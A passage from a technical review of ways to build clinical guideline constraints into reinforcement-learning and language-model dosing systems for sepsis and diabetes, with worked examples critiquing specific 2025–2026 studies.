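Software can translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks only the history the rule depends on. This one has four states: no recent increase, one increase, two increases in a row, and rule broken. If the example patient's norepinephrine rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in one window and to 0.50 in the next, the automaton moves from the first state to the second and then to the third. If the following window has no vasopressin, it moves to the fourth and stays there. Developers can add the automaton's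 state to the patient's recorded state, which turns the rule into an ordinary cost of 1 for entering the fourth state.

Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, put such rules into training in another way. Their policies are transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict the next item in a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. They estimate the probability that the sequences a policy generates will satisfy the formula, and convert it into a logic loss $L_\varphi$. They then train on the combination

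$$L=\alpha L_\varphi+(1-\alpha)L_D$$

where $L_D$ is the usual prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the balance. In navigation tasks, this improved compliance with the rules while keeping returns competitive with policies trained without them. The method has yet to face medical data, where the records are noisier and a rule may depend on measurements that nobody took.

Like the penalty that Jia and colleagues used, $\alpha$ is a fixed weight, so training encourages compliance but doesn't guarantee it. Unlike a filter, training can handle rules that no single action breaks, such as "The patient should eventually come off norepinephrine." A filter can't block any particular dose for breaking that rule, because stopping the drug later is always possible.

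### Setting the budget after training

A policy trained for one budget may not suit every hospital or patient. Changing the budget normally means retraining the policy, which a hospital that bought its policy can't do. Making the budget an input instead lets one policy cover a range of budgets.

During training, the constrained decision transformer learns to predict each recorded decision from the total reward and total cost that followed it. In use, the operator enters a desired reward and a permitted cost, and the network predicts the action that would usually go with them. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred from those amounts.

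*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this design. The network learns to match both numbers, so it treats the limit on violations as a target. If an operator allows five violations, the network selects decisions that typically led to five, even though the operator would be happy with none.

They also show that the results can differ widely from the request if few records match it. Let $\alpha_F$ be the probability, under the clinicians' past behaviour, that a patient's course has the requested reward and cost. Their bound on the difference grows in proportion to

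$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions. If half the recorded courses match, the bracket is 4. If 1% match, it is 102. A hospital would most want a high reward with almost no violations for a fragile patient, and such courses may be rare in the records. The policy can therefore be least reliable at the strictest budgets.

RCDT adds a cost penalty to the training objective and adjusts the penalty's weight as the Lagrangian method does. It also gives more influence to recorded courses with a good combination of reward and cost. The paper that introduced RCDT reports that it balanced reward and cost better than earlier methods on a standard set of benchmark tasks.

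Su et al. (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also criticise treating reward and cost alike, and their method met its cost limits in 35 of 38 tasks. Three failures in 38 would be hard to accept in a dosing system, especially since a hospital can't safely run a policy to measure its true cost, as developers can on benchmark tasks.

### Constrained training followed by a filter

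Training a policy with a constraint budget still allows individual violations, so developers can add an action filter. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) measured the separate contributions of the constrained training and the filter. They used ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment built from MIMIC-III, and four constraints based on the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline.

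The training method combines constraint-penalised Q-learning, an offline method that takes account of constraint violations, with implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the records. A Lagrangian term penalises violations. Over five runs, the resulting policy had a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods compared, and 78.4% of simulated patients survived. A filter then reduced the violation rate to 0.41% and changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. The abstract reports this as a 97.2% reduction, but the two rates work out to 98.2%.

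The lowest violation rate among the trained policies was more than one in five. The filter removed nearly all the violations by replacing the action, so a permitted alternative was usually available and the trained policy had not chosen it. Possible reasons include a limit on violations that was too loose, a penalty that was too small, and estimates of violations that were too low.

Overruling a policy this often also makes its value estimates less reliable, because they are calculated as if its later choices will be followed. If the filter changed each decision independently with a probability of 21%, it would intervene at least once for 99% of patients with 18 decisions. Nambiar and colleagues proved a bound on the loss from filtering, but it depends on the probability of at least one intervention, so it guarantees almost nothing here. Using only permitted actions in the value update during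 training would match the filter better.

The remaining 0.41% needs an explanation, because a filter that enforces only action constraints should leave no violations. One likely source is rules about the patient's condition, such as a minimum blood pressure, which some patients do not meet on arrival. Another is conflicts between rules that leave no permitted action. The filter may also check a simpler version of a rule than the evaluation does.

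The rate is small, but the risk accumulates over a stay. If violations occur independently at this rate for each decision, about 7% of patients with 18 decisions would experience at least one. Before using such a system, a hospital would need to sort these cases by cause. Patients who arrive with low pressure need treatment, but if rules conflict or their definitions don't match, the constraints need to be corrected.

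## Writing the cost function by hand, by language model or from clinicians' records

Constrained training enforces only what its cost function counts as a violation. Fang and colleagues compared three cost functions for a sepsis policy that sets fluid and vasopressor doses: one they wrote by hand, one they obtained from the language model GPT-4, and one they inferred from clinicians' records.

### Two written cost functions

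The hand-written function adds 1 for more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and 1 for more than 1 µg/kg/min of vasopressor:

$$c_{\text{hand}}=\mathbf{1}[V_4>2000]+\mathbf{1}[n'>1]$$

Here $V_4$ is the fluid volume in the four-hour window, in millilitres, and $n'$ is the proposed vasopressor dose.

The dose of 0.90 µg/kg/min proposed for the example patient has a cost of 0 because it is just under the limit. The fluid limit, by contrast, can penalize treatment that follows the guideline. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's suggested minimum of 30 mL/kg is 2,400 mL for the example patient, and giving that volume within one window incurs a cost of 1. The same is true of giving the suggested minimum to any patient over about 67 kg, because the limit does not adjust for body weight.

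GPT-4's version sensibly added a cost for sudden increases, but whether that cost applies to the step from 0.30 to 0.90 depends on the threshold. A cost for increases alone would also assign no cost to dangerous sudden decreases. A reviewer can easily miss such an omission because every line of the function looks reasonable. The functions that MedGuideX generates from guidelines also need to be reviewed for omissions.

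### Meeting a dose limit by withholding the drug

The policy trained with the hand-written cost almost stopped giving vasopressor. According to the appendix, its highest dose was 0.0011 µg/kg/min. The example patient is receiving more than 270 times that dose and still has a blood pressure of 58 mmHg.

This policy satisfies the vasopressor limit. The hand-written cost is zero for every dose up to 1 µg/kg/min, so it doesn't distinguish adequate treatment from none. Only the reward can favor a higher dose, and the learner has to estimate that reward from records in which the sickest patients received the most drug. If the recorded state leaves out part of how sick they were, high doses will look less useful than they are.

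The estimated cost can be misleading for the same reason. A dose's cost value includes violations later in the stay. Suppose 15% of patients receiving 0.30 µg/kg/min eventually need more than 1 µg/kg/min, compared with 1% of those receiving no vasopressor (both figures are invented). A learner that can't fully account for severity will attribute some of the difference to the dose. Under a budget of 0.05 violations per patient, it may then avoid 0.30 µg/kg/min, even though that dose breaks no rule. A limit on high doses can suppress moderate ones in this way, though this may not be what happened in the experiment.

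A minimum-treatment constraint would put a cost on the other side. The earlier rule against lowering the vasopressor while the pressure is below 60 mmHg becomes:

$$c_{\text{min}}=\mathbf{1}[m<60]\;\mathbf{1}[n'<n]$$

As before, $m$ is the mean arterial pressure and $n$ is the current dose. For the example patient, with no fluid given in the window, the costs are:

| Proposed dose (µg/kg/min) | Hand-written cost | With minimum-treatment cost |
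|---|---|---|
| 0.0011 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.10 | 1 | 1 |

The near-zero dose now counts as a violation. The proposed 0.90 still costs nothing, so the developer would need a step limit as well.

The new rule does not protect a patient with a pressure of 55 mmHg who has not started a vasopressor. The current dose is zero and no proposal can be lower, so the policy could withhold the drug indefinitely without breaking the rule. Requiring any dose above zero wouldn't help, because a dose of 0.0011 would be enough. The developer has to specify a meaningful starting dose, probably from the hospital's protocol, along with exceptions for patients who need fluid first or whose low pressure is expected.

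The minimum-treatment cost also needs its own budget. If it shares a budget of 0.1 violations per patient with the maximum-dose cost, a policy that never overdoses can use the whole budget on undertreatment.

The two rules can still conflict. For a patient at 1.2 µg/kg/min whose pressure is 58 mmHg, staying at 1.2 breaks the maximum and any reduction breaks the minimum. A filter can detect this conflict, but the learner would weigh one violation against the other during training, and the developer might never notice.

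### Inferring the cost from clinicians' records

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning aims to remove the need to write the rules. Liu et al. (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as using demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints those experts follow. The applications they highlight are self-driving cars, robot control and sports analytics.

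Suppose the reward favours a dose of 0.90 for patients like the one in the example, but clinicians almost never give it. They may be following a rule that the reward leaves out. The method searches for a cost function under which their choices make sense.

Fang and colleagues call their version the Constraint Transformer. It works as follows:

1. Treat the clinicians' recorded treatment courses as examples of acceptable care.
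2. Train a generative model on the records and use it to simulate other courses, including unsafe ones.
3. Pass each course through a transformer, which assigns a cost to every step using that step and the ones before it.
4. Weight the steps by their importance and combine them into a cost for the whole course.
5. Adjust the network so that simulated courses cost more and clinicians' courses cost less.
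6. Give the resulting cost function to an offline algorithm that learns a policy under a cost limit.

In a simplified form, the network gives a course $\tau$ a total cost $C_\phi(\tau)=\sum_t w_t c_t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$, $w_t$ is its weight and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. A standard objective for the contrast in step 5 is

$$\max_\phi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clinicians}}\big[\log(1-C_\phi(\tau))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\big[\log(1-C_\phi(\tau))\big]$$

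If clinicians' courses and simulated courses both have a cost of 0.2, the objective is zero. If clinicians' courses have a cost of 0.2 and simulated ones 0.7, the objective rises to about 0.98. The network therefore learns to assign cost to whatever distinguishes simulated courses from clinicians' courses.

Using the earlier steps is an advantage over the hand-written function. A norepinephrine dose of 0.90 means something different after 0.80 than after 0.30, and a cost based only on the present measurements and dose doesn't reflect that difference. The weights also let one dangerous moment count for more than many uneventful hours.

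The method depends heavily on the simulated courses, since the records don't label any treatment as unsafe. If most simulated courses contain overdoses, the network may not learn a cost for underdosing. The generative model may also produce unrealistic data, such as heart rates that fluctuate too smoothly. The network could then learn to recognise simulated data instead of unsafe treatment, and the objective would still improve.

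A separate cost function may not be necessary. When clinicians avoid a dose, they may be following a constraint, or the reward may be wrong. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether researchers could infer the constraint as part of the reward instead. This is attractive partly because it could simplify the computation. Inferring a separate constraint usually involves three nested problems: finding a policy for a given cost function and penalty weight, finding the weight, and finding the cost function itself.

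Fang and colleagues remark that no other offline work was available, but Quan, Xu and Liu had presented an offline method for inferring constraints at a machine learning conference earlier that year (*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, 2024). Comparing the two methods would help show whether the sepsis results depend on the Constraint Transformer's design.

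### Did the inferred cost work better?

Fang and colleagues report that their method captures unsafe states, makes unsafe behaviour less likely and produces strategies that approximate lower mortality. Part of the evidence is a score, ω, which ranks patients by how closely their recorded treatment agreed with the policy and compares that ranking with who survived. The score would be about 50% if agreement were unrelated to survival.

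The policy trained with the hand-written cost scored 59.85% for vasopressors. It recommends almost no vasopressor for any patient, so its ranking puts the patients who received the least drug first. Those patients were generally less ill and more likely to survive. Because a policy of withholding the drug can score around 60%, a score at that level doesn't show that following a policy would help patients.

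Even on this score, the inferred cost was not consistently best. GPT-4's cost did best on two of the three measures with one learning algorithm, but with another it did worse than using no cost. The results evidently depended too much on the algorithm for the experiment to establish a general ranking of the three sources.

The policy trained with the inferred cost also never gave more than 0.11 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. That maximum would cut the example patient's infusion by nearly two-thirds while the blood pressure was already too low. Judging from the medians of the dose levels, more than 60% of the nonzero vasopressor doses in the MIMIC-III data used by Jia and colleagues were probably above 0.11 µg/kg/min. A policy with such a low maximum will avoid excessive doses but undertreat many patients in severe shock.

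It also had the worst doubly robust estimate in the preprint's table. This off-policy evaluation method combines a learned estimate of the policy's value with reweighted records, and it can remain accurate if one of the two is wrong. The low estimate counts against the claim that inferring the cost produced a better policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy is harmful, because both parts can be wrong when there is little data.

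One of the reported errors is hard to reconcile with the maximum dose. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference between the policy's doses and the clinicians', with extra weight on large differences. For the policy trained with the inferred cost, the vasopressor RMSE was 1.13. For a policy giving practically no drug, it was 0.32, which means that the root-mean-square of the clinicians' own doses was also about 0.32. If $d$ is a clinician's dose and the policy's dose is between 0 and 0.11, the squared difference is at most $d^2+0.11^2$. The RMSE can therefore be no more than

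$$\sqrt{0.32^2+0.11^2}\approx 0.34$$

The reported value is more than three times that. Either the two figures use different scales or patients, or one is wrong. Until somebody resolves this, the preprint provides little basis for judging how far the policy departs from clinical practice.

### What clinicians' records can't teach

Even in a better experiment, constraints inferred from clinicians' records would reflect how clinicians already practice, whereas guideline panels write recommendations partly to change that practice.

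The records might come from hospitals where doctors routinely kept the mean arterial pressure of patients over 65 at 75–80 mmHg. An inferred cost could then classify 62 mmHg as unsafe because it is rare in the records, even though the 2026 guideline suggests 60–65 mmHg for this group. If the records came from years when doctors often used starches as resuscitation fluids, the inferred cost of starches could be close to zero, despite a strong recommendation against them.

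Yan and colleagues argue that methods that keep a policy close to clinicians' actions imitate choices that favour short-term rewards. This criticism applies even more directly to constraints inferred from clinicians' records, because they turn common practice into the standard for judging other treatments.

Inference may be more useful for finding rules that nobody has thought to write down. Developers could look for treatments with a high inferred cost and ask clinicians whether they recognise a reason. They could also examine cases where the inferred cost conflicts with the guideline, since either could be out of date. But the Constraint Transformer's neural network outputs numbers, so clinicians would have to work out a rule from examples before they could approve it.

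### A language model designs the reward

Several papers from 2026 supply medical knowledge in softer forms than a constraint. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used language models to design rewards for sepsis treatment, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. Their method, medR, starts with a statistical summary of each measurement in the records. A language model selects the important measurements several times, a majority vote decides which to keep, and clinicians check the selection. The language model then writes several candidate reward functions in Python.

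The reward has the form

$$R_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

where $\Phi$ is a score for the patient's condition and $C$ is a cost for the intensity of treatment. The score is higher when measurements are closer to normal. Old measurements count for less, so a normal heart rate recorded 12 hours ago contributes less than a recent one. The score also decays over time to discourage unnecessarily long stays.

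Xu and colleagues compare this reward to the Lagrangian form of a constrained Markov decision process. But the weight $\lambda$ doesn't adjust to meet a budget, so the treatment cost is an ordinary penalty that guarantees no limit on the dose or the average number of violations.

The first two terms have another consequence. When the learner adds the discounted rewards over a stay of $T$ steps, the intermediate scores cancel:

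$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R_t=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,T)-\Phi(s_0,0)-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t C(a_t)$$

Suppose there is no discounting and a patient's score goes from 0.4 to 0.1, then to 0.8 and finally to 0.6. The changes add up to 0.2. A patient whose score rose steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 gets the same total without the drop to 0.1. Apart from the treatment cost, the total depends only on the first and last scores.

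The time decay makes this more worrying because, if it brings the final score close to zero in a long stay, the patient's condition at the end hardly affects the total either. The main way left to increase the reward is then to give less treatment. Earlier recovery can still increase the reward if it shortens the stay, but the design has some of the same bias towards undertreatment as a cost function with only upper limits. Xu and colleagues report that medR led to lower doses than conventional rewards did, and they interpret this as more efficient treatment. Lower doses alone can't show whether patients received enough.

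To choose among the candidate rewards, the researchers calculated three correlations on past records. These measured whether the reward was higher for patients who survived and stayed stable, whether it was lower when measurements were old, and whether it favoured improvement with little treatment. They then trained policies on the rewards and measured how well these agreed with clinicians' decisions for patients who survived. For vasopressors in sepsis, agreement was 78.47% for policies trained on both medR's best reward and a reward based on SOFA scores.

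They also estimated each policy's value by giving more weight to recorded treatment courses that more closely matched its choices. In sepsis, the estimate was −12.37 for medR and −54.50 for clinicians, which they describe as a 77.3% improvement. The policy trained on the SOFA-based reward reached −13.12, an improvement of about 76% by the same calculation, and its confidence interval overlaps with medR's. The reward used for this evaluation also came from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, so a high estimate means that the policy does well by that model's reward, which may differ from what clinicians or patients want.

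### Clinical descriptions as input to the policy

*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts medical knowledge into the description of the patient instead of into the reward. At each four-hour step, fixed templates turn measurements into three short texts on the patient's overall condition, response to recent treatment and current risks. For the example patient, the text on risks might mention persistent low blood pressure and a risk of poor organ perfusion, without recommending a dose.

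A small language model, whose parameters stay fixed, converts each text into a list of 896 numbers. A decision transformer without the constrained version's cost limit receives these lists along with the usual measurements and a desired return. It first learns to imitate clinicians. A second network, the forecaster, learns to predict the patient's next state and the change in SAPS-II, a score of illness severity.

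The next stage of training uses the forecaster to compare the clinician's treatment with alternatives. Fluid and vasopressor doses each have five levels, and an alternative can differ from the clinician's treatment by up to two levels in each. The policy's preferred treatment is also a candidate, even if it differs by more. The method discards candidates with uncertain predictions, then trains the policy towards the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted change in SAPS-II, if that change is lower than the one predicted for the clinician's treatment.

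These checks limit some extrapolation, but they set no maximum or minimum dose. If the levels match those in earlier MIMIC-III studies, the example patient's move from 0.30 to 0.90 would be a change of only one level, so it would count as a nearby alternative. ClinSDT doesn't guarantee that a recommendation complies with a guideline, and Wu and colleagues don't test compliance.

Wu and colleagues measured how much each method's forecaster predicted SAPS-II would fall. On MIMIC-III, the predicted improvement over ten steps was 8.75 points for ClinSDT and 2.94 for the next-best method. On MIMIC-IV, the figures were 0.45 and 0.10. Because each method used its own forecaster, a method can score higher if its forecaster predicts larger falls for the same treatment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers aren't on a shared scale. The decision transformers also received a target return taken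 from what later happened to each test patient, which a doctor wouldn't know at the start of treatment.

The texts' contribution is also unclear. The ten-step estimate was 1.53 with all three texts removed and between 0.84 and 1.37 with only one removed. The five-step estimate was 2.79 with only the text about current risks, about twice the full method's 1.36. The results would probably be less erratic if each text added useful clinical knowledge.

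### Guideline rules with adjustable weights

Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Delphi*, come closer to using guidelines as constraints. They translated guideline recommendations supplied by physicians into if-then rules meant to set safety boundaries. They also extracted rules from a neural network already trained on the records to estimate action values. These rules are meant to capture treatments that the network associates with high rewards.

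The rules apply by degrees. For example, one rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. Delphi scores how low the pressure is on a smooth curve centred on 65 mmHg, and how high the lactate is on a curve centred on 2.5 mmol/L. It multiplies the two scores together, then by a weight between 0 and 1 that it adjusts during training.

With a pressure of 58 mmHg and an assumed lactate of 3.8 mmol/L, the example patient would have values of about 0.80 and 0.66. At a weight of 0.8, the rule's support for a medium dose is

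$$0.8\times0.80\times0.66\approx0.42$$

If training lowered the weight to 0.1, the support would fall to about 0.05. The rule would then have little effect, even though neither the patient's illness nor the guideline had changed. A learned weight is useful for a rule of thumb that may not hold in every hospital, but when clinicians have decided to forbid a dose, learning the weight lets unreliable records weaken the prohibition.

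The example rule also leaves out the current dose. If "medium" is the middle of five levels, it could mean about 0.135 µg/kg/min, the median in Jia and colleagues' version of the scale. The rule would then support cutting the example patient's infusion by more than half while their blood pressure was too low.

Delphi selects a treatment by combining the rules' support with the network's action values, so a high enough action value can outweigh a rule. The rules extracted from the earlier network may also repeat its mistakes. If that network overestimated the benefit of a dose, the error could affect the choice through both the action value and a rule. Delphi offers no per-decision guarantee and sets no budget for violations.

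Tao and colleagues tested it on 4,189 treatment courses from MIMIC-III. One off-policy estimate fell from 1.47 to 0.91 when they removed the rules, but a version averaged over repeated resampling of the data was slightly better without them, at 0.80 compared with 0.78. The rules did improve agreement with clinicians on individual decisions. As with inferred costs, that is weak evidence of safety because clinicians can agree on a poor treatment.

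Eight intensive-care physicians also rated decisions for 50 patients without being told which came from Delphi and which from the original clinicians. On a seven-point scale, they gave Delphi 5.01 for safety and the clinicians 4.54. They said they would adopt 83.75% of Delphi's recommendations and 78% of the clinicians' decisions.

Tao and colleagues attribute the higher understandability ratings partly to explanations written by a language model. The physicians spent about 12 seconds on each of Delphi's suggestions, compared with 4 seconds on each of the clinicians' decisions. If Delphi's suggestions were the only ones with explanations, the physicians may have guessed their source or found them more convincing because of the explanations. The physicians' most common reason for rejecting a recommendation was that it left out an important factor. Tao and colleagues don't report how often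 the final recommendations broke the guideline rules, although they could have counted the violations automatically using the rules they had already written.

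## Looking up the guideline at the time of the decision

Filters, cost functions and weighted rules all fix the guideline's content before the system is used on patients. Retrieval at query time leaves the guideline as text, and a language model applies the relevant passages when a decision is due. Nobody has to turn each recommendation into code in advance, so the method can in principle cover a whole guideline, and a hospital can update it by replacing a document. The drawback is that the model interprets the text again for every decision, and no clinician checks the interpretation before it is applied.

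### From guideline text to a verdict on a dose

Retrieval has five steps:

1. Split the guideline into short passages, ideally one recommendation in each.
2. Index the passages. An embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Write a query from the patient's state. For the example patient it might be "adult in septic shock, low blood pressure despite norepinephrine, large dose increase proposed".
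4. Embed the query in the same way and retrieve the passages whose lists are most similar.
5. Give the passages, the patient's data and a question to a language model.

The usual measure of similarity between a query $q$ and a passage $p$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and is close to 0 for unrelated texts. A high score means that the texts cover the same topic, but the recommendation may still not apply to the patient. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's target of 65 mmHg for adults and its range of 60–65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or older share most of their words. A query about a 70-year-old with low pressure could score about the same against both, and the search might return only the general adult target.

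*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) built such an index from British hospital guidelines. A language model split each paragraph into overlapping sections and wrote a question for each section to answer, to make the search less sensitive to differences in wording. The guidelines for 24 acute-care topics became 987 sections averaging 31 words. Including the questions in the index improved the search with two embedding models and worsened it with a third.

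A dosing system has no clinician typing a question, so it has to build the query from measurements. Embedding models tend to handle numbers poorly, so developers will probably convert a reading into words such as "low blood pressure" first. That conversion applies a threshold before the search begins. If the cutoff for "low" is 65 mmHg, the query will wrongly describe a 70-year-old at 62 mmHg as having low blood pressure.

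### Proposing a dose, vetoing a dose or supplying a limit

In the simplest design, the language model reads the passages and proposes the dose itself. Any mistake then goes straight into the recommendation.

If the language model can only veto doses, the learned policy still chooses them. The policy proposes 0.90 µg/kg/min, and the language model checks whether the retrieved passages permit it. If the language model wrongly permits the dose, the recommendation is the same as it would have been without the check, although clinicians may trust it more because it passed. If the language model wrongly blocks a dose, the patient may miss an increase they need, so the system also needs a rule for what happens after a veto.

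The language model can also fill in the parameters of a fixed check by returning a limit, a unit and the line of the guideline they came from. Ordinary code then converts the units, multiplies the limit by the patient's weight and compares the result with the proposed dose. The language model does no arithmetic, but it can still return the wrong limit. MedGuideX's guideline functions do similar work in advance, which gives clinicians time to inspect them.

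### Four ways to miss an overdose

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline gives no maximum norepinephrine dose, so a system that searches only that guideline should find nothing that forbids 0.90 µg/kg/min. It should report that the guideline doesn't settle the question. For the system to veto a dose like this, the hospital has to add its own protocol to the index. Suppose the protocol contains these two sentences, invented for this example: "Do not run norepinephrine above 80 µg/min. Until vasopressin is running, the limit is 40 µg/min."

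The example patient weighs 80 kg and is not receiving vasopressin. The proposed dose works out at 72 µg/min, which is above 40, so the model should veto it. The table shows how one mistake at any point would let the dose through:

| Mistake | What the model compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 µg/min with a limit of 40 | Veto |
| Wrong passage: the pressure target | 58 mmHg with a target of 65 | Allow |
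| Missed exception: only the first sentence | 72 µg/min with a limit of 80 | Allow |
| Unit error: ignores "per kilogram" | 0.90 with a limit of 40 | Allow |
| Wrong arithmetic: 0.90 × 80 = 7.2 | 7.2 µg/min with a limit of 40 | Allow |

The search often misses exceptions when the guideline is split into passages. If the protocol's two sentences end up in separate passages, the search may return only the first. The sepsis guideline, for example, puts its advice for hospitals without vasopressin in a remark on epinephrine. Longer passages would keep more exceptions with their rules, but would also give the language model more irrelevant text.

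A unit error is also harder to notice here than in Clinical Quality Language, because a language model will usually give an answer even when the units don't match.

As an illustration, suppose the system finds the right passage 95% of the time, reads it with its exceptions 95% of the time, and applies it correctly to the patient's numbers 95% of the time. If the three steps succeed or fail independently, the whole process succeeds in

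$$0.95^3\approx 0.86$$

of decisions, so about one in seven contains a mistake. Independence matters less than one might expect. If the mistakes never coincide, the figure is 85%, and if they always affect the same decisions, it is 95%. Some mistakes also leave the verdict unchanged. A model that missed the exception would still correctly veto 90 µg/min. But patients need many decisions, and at 86% each, only about 6% of stays with 18 independent decisions would be free of mistakes.

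### Selecting lines instead of rewriting them

Many retrieval systems have a language model rewrite the retrieved text into an answer, and the model can introduce a dose that the guideline doesn't contain. Ive and colleagues tested a way to prevent this. The language model first chooses the relevant guideline from a list. It then reads a copy with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Ordinary code prints those lines, so every word of the answer comes from the guideline.

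They tested the method on 96 questions that clinicians had written about acute-care guidelines at University College London Hospital. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output, and precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference answer. The last two rows of the table use GPT-OSS-120B, an open model:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Mean length (words) |
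|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search alone, best version | 0.86 | 0.24 | 182 |
| Model copies sentences | 0.83 | 0.79 | 45 |
| Model selects line numbers | 0.94 | 0.54 | 109 |

Three clinicians then compared the answers with the guidelines. They judged 62.5% of the line-number answers "just right". Another 8.3% had minor omissions, 29% contained unnecessary additions, and none had a major omission. A different prompt asked the model for the smallest safe set of sentences and told it to label the safety-critical ones. That prompt produced major omissions in 16.7% of answers, probably because the request for brevity outweighed the request for safety.

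The line-number method looks like the better choice for a dosing check, where extra text is usually a smaller problem than a missing exception. But although the clinicians found no major omissions in 96 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. They also rated four of these answers irrelevant. An irrelevant answer leaves out everything the question asked for, so they evidently defined "major omission" more narrowly. In a veto system, those four would count as wrong passages.

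The recall of 0.94 may also overstate performance, because the reference answers for this hospital were lines selected from its guidelines. Recall fell to 0.57 on 50 questions about longer cancer guidelines, for which clinicians had written the reference answers in their own words. Some of that drop must reflect different wording, since the measure counts only matching words. On national guidelines that averaged more than 5,000 words, still shorter than the sepsis guideline, GPT-5-mini kept a recall of 0.94 but selected 441 words per answer, with a precision of 0.15.

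Another method usually had the highest recall on the longer documents. In this method, one language model drafts an answer from memory, and a second looks for guideline sentences that support or correct it. This could be risky in a dosing check because the draft may reflect an old edition, and the search would then start from the old recommendation.

### Applying guidance to a dose

The questions in SafeLLM cover what a guideline recommends, not whether a particular dose suits a particular patient. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), an Oxford thesis, provides evidence on dosing decisions for individual patients, using simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every 15 minutes, a language model set an insulin rate between 0 and 9 units per hour, aiming to keep blood glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Luo tested prompts with and without expert guidance. Any guidance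 was already in the prompt, so the model didn't have to retrieve it. The guidance covered insulin's delayed effect, the danger of overlapping doses and the need to stop insulin when glucose fell below 70 mg/dL.

With this guidance, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model not trained for this task, averaged 62.8% on a normalised measure of reward across age groups, compared with 66.1% for the best reinforcement learning policy. The language model did better than the policy in adults (94.3% against 78.1%) but much worse in children (20.3% against 40.2%), whose glucose is more volatile.

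Luo also examined the model's written reasoning about a nine-year-old with a glucose of 164 mg/dL. The model assumed that 0.5 units of insulin would lower the child's glucose by 100 mg/dL. Lowering it to the model's chosen target of 80 would then take

$$(164-80)\times\frac{0.5}{100}=0.42\ \text{units}$$

Instead, the model divided by 0.5, as if one unit lowered glucose by 0.5 mg/dL. It also dropped the subtraction and misplaced a decimal point, which gave 32.8 units. The simulator's parameters give about 2.36 units. Spreading 32.8 units over 15 minutes requires 131 units per hour. The model compared this with the maximum of 9, found it too high, and answered 5, with no calculation to support it.

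A filter with a maximum of 9 would pass that answer, and a clinician who saw only the final rate might find it reasonable. Checking the output can keep a dose within a range, but it can't show that the dose is unconnected to the reasoning given for it.

Later, the same child's glucose fell from 158 to 96 mg/dL in half an hour. The model estimated a daily insulin requirement of 99.6 units, when the true figure was 17.5, and recommended 2.84 units per hour. Its prompt included a warning to consider the accumulated dose and the delay before insulin acts. A retrieval system that finds the right passage could fail in the same way.

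Asking the Qwen2.5 models to reason step by step often led to higher doses and more episodes of dangerously low glucose, especially in the smaller models. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. The 72-billion-parameter version did better on the first example, recommending 4 units per hour. The worked examples illustrate possible failures but don't measure how often they occur.

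*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) is a more direct test of retrieval in diabetes care. It compared a model grounded in retrieved text with clinicians, using written cases about continuous glucose monitoring. The results support using such a model to explain glucose patterns to patients, but the conclusion explicitly leaves dose adjustment and other individual treatment decisions to clinicians. Good performance at explaining guidance is therefore weak evidence that a retrieval system can veto a dose.

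### SepsisAgent and its five rules

Two recent sepsis systems combine language models with offline learning, but neither retrieves guideline text. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first, SepsisAgent, which is built on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. SepsisAgent's prompt always contains the same five rules, adapted from the 2021 edition of the sepsis guideline.

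Every four hours, SepsisAgent chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels. It sends up to three combinations at a time to a simulator, a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV records to predict the patient's next state. It then compares the predictions and either tries other combinations or commits to a treatment.

The model first learned to predict death and the need for a vasopressor, and to recommend a treatment with written reasoning. It then learned to use the simulator by imitating worked examples. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning on simulated patients, with rewards for survival and improvement and penalties for guideline violations.

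GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the first stage after seeing each doctor's recorded decision. Its instructions were to reach the same decision without mentioning that it had seen the doctor's. When a doctor departed from the guideline, GPT-4.1 had to argue for the departure, and SepsisAgent then learned to imitate that argument. Wu, Yan and colleagues counted about 5% of doctors' decisions in the test records as departures.

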